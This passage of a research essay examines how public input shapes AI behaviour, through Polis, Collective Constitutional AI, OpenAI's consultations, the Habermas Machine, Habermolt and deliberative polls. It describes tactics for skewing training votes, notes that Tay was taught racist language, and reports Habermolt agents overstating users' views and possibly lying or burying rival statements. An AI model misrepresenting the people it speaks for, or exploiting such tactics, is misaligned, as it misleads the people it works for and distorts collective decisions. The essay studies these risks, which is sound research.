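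Participants can gain an advantage by how they word a statement. In Taiwan, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Someone who wanted a proposal to fail could submit it early in an offensive form and hope that moderators would reject a politer version as a duplicate.

Polis also automatically counts people as agreeing with the statements they write. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes, Gelauff (2026) used people's votes on other statements to estimate how they would have voted on the ones they wrote. The estimated vote was "disagree" in 18.5% of the 6,980 cases where an estimate was possible. Some of these estimates are probably wrong, and some people may have wanted to test an opponent's argument, so the figure does not measure dishonesty.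 But it suggests that the automatic vote sometimes records a view the writer does not hold.

Once a statement is in, Polis decides who sees it. It picks statements at random but gives some a much higher chance than others. According to the source code, which Gelauff examined, a statement's priority is the square of

*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × a bonus for new statements

where *a* is the share of voters who agreed, *p* is the share who passed, and *E* measures how well the statement separates participants with different views. To calculate the shares, Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements or passes and 2 to the number of votes, so both start at one half.

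If *E* stays the same, a statement whose first voter agrees gets four times the priority of one whose first voter disagrees, and 16 times the priority of one whose first voter passes. After five identical votes, these ratios are 36 and 1,296. A participant who wants to keep a new statement out of sight therefore does better to pass than to disagree, although a pass is supposed to mean that she is unsure. Normally she casts only one of the first five votes. But Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so unless the convener requires a login, she may be able to clear the cookie and vote again. (Because of a bug, Polis gave every statement the same priority between March 2025 and July 2026.)

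### What one vote is worth

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they voted. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which voting patterns differ most, and places everyone on a map with those directions as axes. The software divides the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates them best.

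To find statements that all groups support, Polis estimates the rate of agreement in each group and multiplies the rates together:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus. It is meant to protect minorities, because a statement that one group rejects scores badly however large the other groups are. Suppose that 98 people in group A and 38 in group B vote on whether an assistant should state the maximum dose of a medicine:

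| Situation | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 94 of 98 | 30 of 38 | 0.736 |
| One supporter in A votes disagree | 93 of 98 | 30 of 38 | 0.729 |
| One supporter in B votes disagree | 94 of 98 | 29 of 38 | 0.713 |
| One opponent in A gets herself counted in B | 94 of 97 | 30 of 39 | 0.726 |

With honest votes, the score is 95/100 × 31/40. A vote in group B changes the score about three times as much as a vote in group A, because B has about a third as many supporters. If the developer adopts every statement that scores at least 0.723, one person in group B can block a rule that 91% of voters support.

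If the groups and the cutoff were fixed, a participant who judged each statement separately and knew whether she supported it could do no better than vote honestly, since agreeing can only raise a statement's score. But the groups depend on the votes. In the last row of the table, an opponent from group A has voted like group B on the statements that divide the two groups, so the software counts her as a member of B. Her vote on the dose statement is the same as before, but it now lowers that statement's score more. A second opponent who did this would push the score below the cutoff. These opponents lose little by voting falsely, because statements that divide the groups score too low for adoption anyway. Conveners can set Polis to show people which statements divide the groups while they vote.

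A pass counts against a statement as much as a disagreement does. A participant who is unsure but leans towards agreeing should therefore vote "agree" if she wants to help the statement. This incentive makes it harder for a developer to learn how many people lack information.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If it split group B into two halves that voted alike, B's rate of agreement would enter the product twice, and the score would fall from 0.736 to 0.55. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes and matched the number Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. One reason is that Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order of votes can affect the groups. This makes Polis harder to manipulate precisely, but it can also help or hurt honest participants by chance.

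Most participants probably don't attempt anything so elaborate. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only 8.5% returned for a second. About 16% wrote a statement. People took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority, perhaps because they hesitated to dissent or because unusual opinions take more thought. Gelauff excluded two conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes, but did not test whether participants voted honestly.

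Polis gives the map and the scores to the convener, who decides what to do with them. In Taiwan, face-to-face talks followed, and eventually legislation.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to draw up a constitution for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles from a public consultation. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI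 public input process*, 2023).

The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that a constitution could not implement, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

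Polis found two opinion groups, and Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and turned each one into a training instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

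The researchers merged duplicates, so nobody could give an idea extra weight by submitting it several times. But the limit of 95 ideas made statements compete. Someone who cared most about one borderline statement could have helped it by voting against others near the cutoff, even ones she liked. Polis does not record how strongly people feel, so an honest voter could not show which rule mattered most to her.

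A single vote also counted for more than you would expect from the number of participants. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received only about 139 on average, from roughly a seventh of the participants. One person could therefore sometimes decide whether a borderline rule was included.

However, the researchers chose the cutoff only after the vote, so participants could hardly have aimed at it. This protected the trial against strategic voting, but it would not protect a company that repeated the process, because Huang and colleagues published their data and method. A participant in a second round could work out roughly which statements would be close to the cutoff.

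Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, to see what difference the constitution made. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other model declined to answer.

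Human raters found the models equally helpful. They rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely significant. Anthropic's short policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), describes the models as equally harmless. Although the public model was trained to follow the public's stated principles, its answers to political questions were a little less like those of Americans of every political leaning than the other model's were, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

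Public input clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that the model did what participants wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Two participants who both voted for respectful answers may have disagreed about whether a respectful assistant would tell a worried parent that she was wrong.

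### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

OpenAI has asked people to judge answers instead of principles. It publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to revise the document.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

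OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one method, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside.

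Both methods focused on the largest gaps between people's rankings and the Model Spec. A participant who wanted a rule changed therefore had a reason to put the rule's favoured answer last, even if she thought it second best. This is the same tactic as burying in a Borda count. She could have read the Model Spec to work out which answer to bury, but she would have been one of about a thousand people and could not have known what the internal review would accept. Participants' written reasons may also have made this tactic harder, because a false ranking needs a plausible explanation.

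OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in such public feedback. Anthropic has consulted people about Claude's current constitution in other ways. Askell and colleagues wrote the January 2026 text with contributions from other colleagues, Claude models and outside reviewers. Anthropic reports in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it has talked with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and it hopes these talks may inform the constitution. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes, fears and experiences.

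These conversations can collect reasons and evidence that a vote would miss, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much any one contribution counted. Participants therefore have no formula to exploit if they want to mislead the company, and no assurance that telling the truth will make a difference.

### The Habermas Machine

AI mediators use a language model to write a single statement for a whole group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

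1. The members of a small group each write an opinion on a question.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members write critiques of the winner, and the system drafts and ranks new candidates that take the critiques into account.

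Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and they tended to move closer together in their views. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results. The preference is modest, but a machine that does about as well as a human mediator can serve many more groups.

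The voting rule in the fourth step is the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats every other, it wins. With three candidates, the majorities may instead run in a circle, and the method then ignores the narrowest majority. Suppose that seven people rank a frank, a guarded and a refusing statement about medicines:

| Number of people | Honest ranking | Ranking after three people misreport |
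|---|---|---|
| 2 | Frank, guarded, refusing | Frank, guarded, refusing |
| 3 | Guarded, frank, refusing | Guarded, refusing, frank |
| 2 | Refusing, frank, guarded | Refusing, frank, guarded |

With honest rankings, the frank statement beats the guarded one by 4 to 3 and the refusing one by 5 to 2, so it wins. If the three people in the middle row bury the frank statement by ranking it last, the refusing statement beats it by 5 to 2. The guarded statement still beats the refusing one by 5 to 2, so the majorities now form a circle. The method ignores the narrowest majority, which is the 4-to-3 preference for the frank statement over the guarded one. The guarded statement then wins, as the three people wanted.

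In the Habermas Machine, however, a model predicts the rankings used in this step, so the three people would have to write opinions that made it predict the false ranking. The system uses the same opinions to draft the candidates, so the lie could also pull the drafts towards refusal, which these people like least. They would need to guess how two language models would respond, which makes lying riskier than in an ordinary vote. But this doesn't guarantee honesty, and somebody who used the system often could learn what works.

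After reading the draft, a member knows roughly where the group stands, and she can also exaggerate the objections in her critique to move the next draft further in her direction. The Schulze method limits what she gains, because it uses only the model's prediction of how she would rank the candidates, not how strongly she feels. But it doesn't limit her influence on the drafts themselves, since the language model may well give more space to a forceful objection than to a mild one.

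### Habermolt and AI representatives

Even with a mediator, people have to read and respond to drafts. Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, removes most of this work. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on the site's first 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views, which Low and colleagues call its memory. It looks for open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. In each one, it writes a short opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the statements agents have proposed. The Schulze method picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

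An agent has no stake of its own in the result, so whether it reveals what its user knows depends mainly on its instructions. Low and colleagues publish the instructions they give to agents hosted on the site. They tell the agent to learn the user's values in the interview, and to write opinions of two to four sentences that open with her position and then give her strongest reason, without hedging or presenting both sides. A nurse's agent could pass on what she has seen at work, but only if she mentioned it, the agent saved it, and it fitted into a sentence or two. Under these instructions, the agent would leave out any evidence against her position.

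These instructions may also cause exaggeration that no user asked for. Low and colleagues looked at 12 cases in which users told an agent that it had misrepresented them, and a common complaint was that it had overstated their views. For example, one user changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Users may rarely catch such errors. Of the 91 people for whom a hosted agent had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

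The agents may also replace their users' views with those of the underlying language model. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed an interview. Longer notes about a user also did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive.

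Users can also connect their own agents, with any instructions they like. Such an agent could bury a rival statement or invent evidence, and it could do the calculations that most people would find tedious. Low and colleagues cite a definition of faithful representation by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which an agent should bring about the same collective outcome that the person it represents would have. By this standard, an agent may have to lie if that person would have lied successfully.

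Low and colleagues worried that, because the same agents write and rank the statements, an agent might write a statement to win instead of to represent its user. In ten deliberations, they compared the site's method with nine others, some of which separated writing from ranking. Two AI judges assessed which statements fitted each user's notes and opinion. By this measure, the site's method was more representative than all the others, including those that separated the two tasks.

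This is reassuring about agents that follow the site's instructions to look for common ground, but it is little evidence about agents whose users tell them to win. The site's method also had an advantage in the comparison, because its statements had emerged over weeks of activity, while the alternatives produced theirs in a single round.

### Who learns what before voting

The toxicologist who noticed a dangerous pattern in an assistant's answers could take part in any of these processes, but her evidence would travel a different distance in each:

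| Process | Where she can put her evidence | Who can use it before voting or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | A statement of up to 140 characters | Participants to whom the software shows it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | A proposed rule, with little room for the reasons behind it | Participants see the rule |
| OpenAI's consultation | Written reasons for her rankings | OpenAI uses them after the rankings are in |
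| Habermas Machine | Her opinion and her critiques | Her group, if the draft includes it |
| Habermolt | Her agent's notes, and from there a short opinion | Other agents when they write statements |

Polis lets participants learn only a little from each other. In conversations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. Most people who voted before the toxicologist wrote her statement would never see it, because few participants return. Those who did see it could not ask her how she knew. Their votes would also be hard to interpret, since an "agree" could mean that they had seen the same pattern or merely found it plausible.

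Participants can also learn from seeing the results. Gershkov and colleagues showed that when people see full vote counts between rounds, they can infer how much evidence there is on each side, even if nobody explains their reasons. But this works only if people vote again after seeing the counts, and in Polis they normally vote once on each statement.

The Habermas Machine comes closest to the discussions that economists have modelled, because every member reads a text based on everyone's opinions and can respond to it. But the system selects drafts that it predicts the group will endorse, so a fact that only one member mentioned may be left out. Low and colleagues found a similar tension in Habermolt, where statements that many agents recognised as their own tended to be general, while specific proposals lost support. A warning about one drug interaction could lose support in the same way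 because it is so specific.

In Habermolt, the agents can read each other's opinions, but the users are usually absent. A hosted agent uses all the opinions when it proposes a statement, but when it ranks statements, its instructions include only its user's notes, her opinion and the statements. The toxicologist's evidence can therefore influence another agent's ranking only if a statement includes it. Even then, the ranking reflects what that agent's user wanted before she heard the evidence.

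Collective Constitutional AI recorded participants' preferences but hardly any of the information they were based on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not deliberate, and suggest that examples of the model's behaviour would have helped them connect abstract principles to actual answers. OpenAI showed participants such examples and recorded their reasons, but it used the reasons to interpret the rankings and did not let participants revise their rankings after reading each other's reasons.

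OpenAI also had information that the participants lacked. During its internal review, it considered risks that did not appear in their responses, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Such a risk may have been a good reason to reject a popular proposal, and some of the people who favoured the proposal might have agreed. OpenAI did not go back to ask them about its final proposals, so their rankings show what they wanted without that information.

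## Do people's wishes about AI depend on what others know?

If people's wishes about AI are private, a developer can settle each query by vote or by the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and keep the guarantees of honesty. If the wishes are interdependent, the impossibility theorems apply, and without payments these theorems hold at every β strictly between 0 and 1. Nobody appears to have measured β for a question about AI. The closest evidence comes from events where people said what they wanted from AI, heard from others, and then answered the same questions again.

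Suppose a user supports the Permissive policy before a discussion and opposes it afterwards. There are four possible reasons:

- She learned something, for example how many overdoses a poison centre has seen.
- A skilful speaker won her over without telling her anything she didn't know.
- She saw that most of the group disagreed with her and went along with them.
- Her answers vary from day to day, and she might have changed this one if nobody had spoken.

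A change in people's wishes counts as interdependence in the theorems' sense only if new information caused it and that information came from someone whose wishes the developer is also asking about. If the information came from a briefing the developer could have written, the developer can give it to everybody before the vote. Values are then private again, and nobody needs a reason to reveal what she knows. A stable average answer doesn't prove that values are private, because the same evidence can raise some people's answers and lower others'.

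### Before and after a weekend of discussion

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should treat their users. It was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people took part, and a control group of 1,108 answered both surveys without deliberating. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compared the two groups' ratings of 36 proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. For five of the proposals, the participants' ratings moved this much more than the control group's (an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference):

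| A chatbot should | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
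| Help with a user's relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | 0.45* | 0.27 | −0.27 |

Across all countries and proposals, 30 of the 144 differences were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation changed some wishes, most clearly those about the use of old conversations, but most stayed roughly the same.

Ratings changed even in the control group, which only filled in the survey twice. Among Americans, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points in the group that deliberated and by 0.37 points in the control group. In Germany, support for secret help with relationships fell by 0.12 points among those who deliberated and by 0.57 points in the control group, so the apparent 0.45-point increase from deliberation comes entirely from the control group's fall. The two groups may also have differed in how open they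 were to changing their minds, since only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey.

The share of participants who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states falsehoods as if they were true rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States and by 7 points in Brazil. But the briefing materials contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, so these gains do not show that participants learned from each other. The gains also explain little about the shifts in opinion, because knowing what a hallucination is has hardly any bearing on whether a chatbot should reuse old conversations.

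Later forums have asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive and personalised such agents should be, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025, six companies took part in a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if, for instance, the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. This openness need not reflect new information, because the approval requirement changes the proposal that people are judging.

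### Similar shifts with no other people present

A deliberative poll combines briefings, experts and other participants, so we can't tell from its results which of these changed people's minds. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) removed the other participants. They took 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including the Meta forum, and asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of them before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three quarters of the people discussed the proposals with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

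The people who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same direction as the deliberators, both on chatbots and on American politics. Those who talked about travel showed no such pattern. Conformity within a group therefore cannot fully explain the shifts in the forums, since the people who discussed the proposals had no group to conform to. They may still have deferred to the model, or it may have persuaded them without informing them.

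If a chatbot can reproduce part of the effect of a weekend's discussion, that part probably depends on facts and arguments that are already public. A developer can give these to everybody without relying on participants who might lie, so this result is more favorable to the private-values approach than it may seem.

However, the chatbot did not bring people closer together. In the original polls, the spread of opinion narrowed, as it also did in groups that used the Habermas Machine, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, that gap was almost unchanged and opinions were slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. Another possibility is that people converge when they learn things from opponents that no chatbot would tell them, which would be interdependence.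 But conformity would also make a group converge, so the narrowing is not enough to establish interdependence.

An experiment in Tanzania separated information from discussion more directly, although its subject was natural gas. Under the registered plan, *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania*, a random subset of people in a national poll would receive detailed information about the gas discovery and the policy options, and some of them, chosen at random, would also deliberate. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues report in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* that deliberation increased support for measures such as independent oversight of the revenue and limits on government borrowing, while information alone did not. They also found no evidence of peer effects in the group discussions.

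The lack of peer effects is evidence against both conformity and interdependence. If people's wishes had depended on what others in their group knew, opinions should have shifted differently in different groups. The experts' answers or the effort of thinking the matter through may have mattered more. The result might not carry over to AI, because few Tanzanian voters had first-hand experience of managing gas revenue, whereas many users of AI assistants have seen one help or mislead someone.

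### People who are unsure of their own wishes

People also change their answers without new information. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, the kind of judgement that researchers have used to train AI systems. They asked six of the questions repeatedly over three to five sessions. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. If everyone were equally likely to depart from their usual answer, 11% to 32% of people would give different answers to the same question in two surveys, even if nothing happened in between.

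Random changes mostly cancel out in a large group's average, but some of the changes Keswani and colleagues found were not random. The more time passed between two of a person's sessions, the less well a single decision rule fitted the answers from both, and some people came to consider fewer facts about the patients. Such changes may be lasting and sincere, but they have nothing to do with other people's information.

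People also have trouble putting their wishes into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent to choose for them. An agent that saw only the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices, while one that saw only the person's instructions predicted 71%. Just two choices were as informative as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices did, so words can convey these preferences. People also did no better than chance at picking the agent that predicted their choices more accurately.

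All the odds and prizes in this experiment were on the screen, so no participant knew anything relevant that the others didn't. People's values were therefore private, meaning they did not depend on what others knew, but people still could not state them well. A strategyproof method gives a person no reason to lie, but it does not help her work out what she wants. A discussion might help her do that, and her stated wishes would then change even though her values did not depend on what others knew.

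Some studies find a similar gap between what people say they want from AI and what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help with, across 750 comparisons in total. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort an email would take, and urgency did not predict them. When the participants ranked the factors afterwards, they put urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. Effort was a close second at 2.18, so the misjudgement is smaller than the order of the rankings suggests.

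Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated answers from 21 AI models. Those who cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text-based measure of it, but they did favour models that other people perceived as strong in that quality. Ratings also reflected concrete requests, as people who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length. So when someone's ratings seem to contradict their stated priorities, the researcher may have measured the wrong thing.

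### Personal settings and shared rules

When people have to share the result, it can be hard to get honest reports from users whose wishes depend on what others know. When each user has a separate copy of the assistant, honest reports are possible even if her wishes depend on what others know, for instance that the franker answers contain more mistakes.

Under a shared rule, other people's use of the assistant can affect everyone. This alone does not make people's values depend on what others know, since a parent may object to frank answers for strangers' teenagers whatever anyone tells her. But most people see only their own conversations, so their views on shared rules must often rest on guesses about what others do with the answers.

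No study has compared these kinds of question directly, but some seem much likelier than others to be interdependent:

| Question | Who else may have relevant evidence | Who bears the effects | Likeliest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and length of answers | Hardly anyone | The user | Private |
| Offensive jokes | People whom the jokes have hurt | The user and anyone she shares them with | Mostly private |
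| Reuse of old conversations | The company | Mostly the user | Private once the company discloses what it does |
| Secret help with messages to other people | People who have received such messages | The recipients | Interdependent |
| Advice about drug doses or other dangers | Nurses, toxicologists, earlier users | The user and people around her | Strongly interdependent |

The Meta forum fits this ordering only loosely. Ratings of inoffensiveness hardly changed, while ratings of the reuse of old conversations did. But views on the use of people's online activity, which also raises privacy questions, did not change. None of the 36 proposals concerned dangerous advice, where β is probably highest. Even there, β is likely to be below 1, because people who agreed on how often the assistant gets a dose wrong could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

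A developer can avoid some of the difficulty by turning shared rules into personal settings. Participants in the November 2025 forum would probably have approved, since Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they preferred agents adapted to their culture over standard ones, and wanted to tell the agent their preferences instead of having it guess from their location or language. Learning personal wishes from ratings is harder. Chen and colleagues found that information about a person improved predictions of her choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points. As long as developers train one model on everyone's ratings, even one person's preference for short answers affects the answers other people get.

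Rules against dangerous advice can less easily become personal settings, because the people who would choose the riskiest setting may be the ones others worry about. Laws can't easily become personal settings either. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The same law applies to a rejected job applicant and an employer who uses such a system, though each knows things about the system that the other doesn't.

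### An experiment to separate the reasons

Researchers could test whether people's wishes about AI depend on what others know by showing one group of participants what other people know and another group only what those people want. They would first collect evidence about an assistant's medical answers from people with experience of them, such as nurses, poison centre staff and ordinary users, and check it where possible. They would also ask these people which policy they favoured.

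The participants would all read the same briefing, containing everything relevant that is already public, and rate two policies, one on the frankness of medical answers and one on tone. The researchers would then assign them at random to five groups and ask for their ratings again:

| What the group sees | What can move its ratings |
|---|---|
| An unrelated text | Noise |
| A fair sample of the contributors' votes | Noise, conformity, and information that people infer from the votes |
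| Votes that the researchers openly say they picked to favour one side | Noise and conformity |
| Appeals that contain no new facts | Noise and persuasion |
| The contributors' evidence, without their votes | Noise, new information, and whatever persuasive force the evidence has |

Two groups see votes because other people's opinions can carry information. If most nurses oppose frank answers, a participant may reasonably conclude that they have seen such answers do harm. She cannot draw that conclusion from votes that the researchers selected for their slant, so if she still follows those votes, she is probably conforming.

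Evidence can also persuade people because it is vivid, regardless of how much it proves. To test for this, the researchers could describe the same kind of mistake in the same words, but tell some participants that it happened in 1 out of 1,000 conversations and others that it happened in 50 out of 1,000. To avoid deceiving anyone, they would need two real kinds of mistake with these frequencies, or two versions of the assistant. People who respond to the information should change their preferences more when the mistake is common, while people who respond only to the story should change them equally in both cases.

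If values are private, the group that sees the evidence should move no more than the groups that see slanted votes or empty appeals. If values are interdependent, the evidence group should move further than those groups on medical answers, in the direction the evidence supports. On tone, all the groups should stay close to the first group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups. That makes 2,000 people in total, not many more than deliberated in the Meta forum.

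A small addition would give a rough estimate of β. Each participant would test the assistant on ten medical questions of her own and rate the policy, then see the results of another participant's ten questions and rate the policy again. If the other person's results changed her rating half as much as equally striking results of her own, β would be about 1/2. The guarantees of the private-values approach require β to be exactly zero, which no experiment could show. But this one could show that β is small enough that nobody would gain much by lying under a method designed for private values.

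## Do people misreport to influence AI systems and deliberation platforms?

Strategyproof training can lose most of the possible welfare in bad cases, and rewarding honesty takes money and effort. These measures are worthwhile if many people would otherwise lie to get their way, but probably not if hardly anyone would. In theory, a single strategic labeler can make the result of some training methods almost arbitrarily bad. In one laboratory jury experiment, however, only about a fifth of participants lied when it benefited them. Neither result measures how people behave when they rate an AI system or vote in a public consultation.

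Misreporting is strategic when someone misstates her preferences or information to change the outcome. Other behaviour can distort the results just as much. A rater who clicks the wrong button, or who has no settled view, makes an honest error. Paid campaigners may say whatever their employer wants, or may sincerely agree with it. Someone who runs fifty automated accounts may be stating her real opinion fifty times. Trolls give false reports for fun or to cause trouble. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and it went offline within 16 hours. They meant to change what it said, but presumably few of them wanted a racist chatbot for their own use.

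A strategyproof rule removes the reason for strategic misreporting, but it cannot make careless raters more careful, offset outside payments to campaigners, or stop someone from voting more than once.

Four kinds of evidence come progressively closer to a system that combines many people's reports to shape a shared AI:

| Evidence | What people's reports affect | What researchers have to go on |
|---|---|---|
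| Music player and TikTok survey | Mostly the person's own recommendations | Real behaviour, and people's accounts of it |
| Bargaining games | An AI that the person or strangers will face | Real choices with a few cents at stake |
| Community Notes | What everyone on a platform sees | A real algorithm with simulated raters |
| Public consultations | Rules for everyone | Real votes, but no record of what voters truly wanted |

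### Listeners and viewers who train their own feeds

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether listeners change their behaviour when they know how a recommender learns from it. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was meant to find out what music the general public likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so the groups' behaviour could differ only because of what they believed.

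| What participants heard | Comparison group | Difference in likes and dislikes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | No information | +2.9 |
| Listening time counts more | No information | −3.0 |
| Personal recommendations will follow | The study is about public taste | +3.6 |

People who heard that likes and dislikes counted used the buttons 11.7 times on average, while those who heard that listening time counted used them 6.4 times. The prospect of recommendations had a larger effect on people who often used music services (4.7 extra likes and dislikes) than on those who rarely did (1.5), as one would expect if people respond to what they stand to gain. Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This is less likely for the group who heard about listening time, because their instructions did not mention likes.

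However, the additional clicks may still be truthful. A listener who learns that likes count may press the button for songs that she would otherwise have enjoyed without reacting. Cen and colleagues did not know which songs each person truly liked, so their experiment shows that people adapt their feedback to the system, but not that they misreport.

The survey that followed gave clearer examples. One participant wrote "I hated that Blink 182 song" but had given it a like anyway, to hear more punk. Others said they held back likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones. About 47% described some behaviour meant to influence recommendations on the platforms they normally used. This figure is very rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples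 of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

The participants who thought the study was about public taste most resemble people who rate a shared assistant. They used the buttons less than the other participants, but Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence that the information about the algorithm affected them less. People may therefore adapt their feedback even when it only contributes to a general average. But these participants may have been following habits from Spotify, where the same behaviour does affect their own recommendations.

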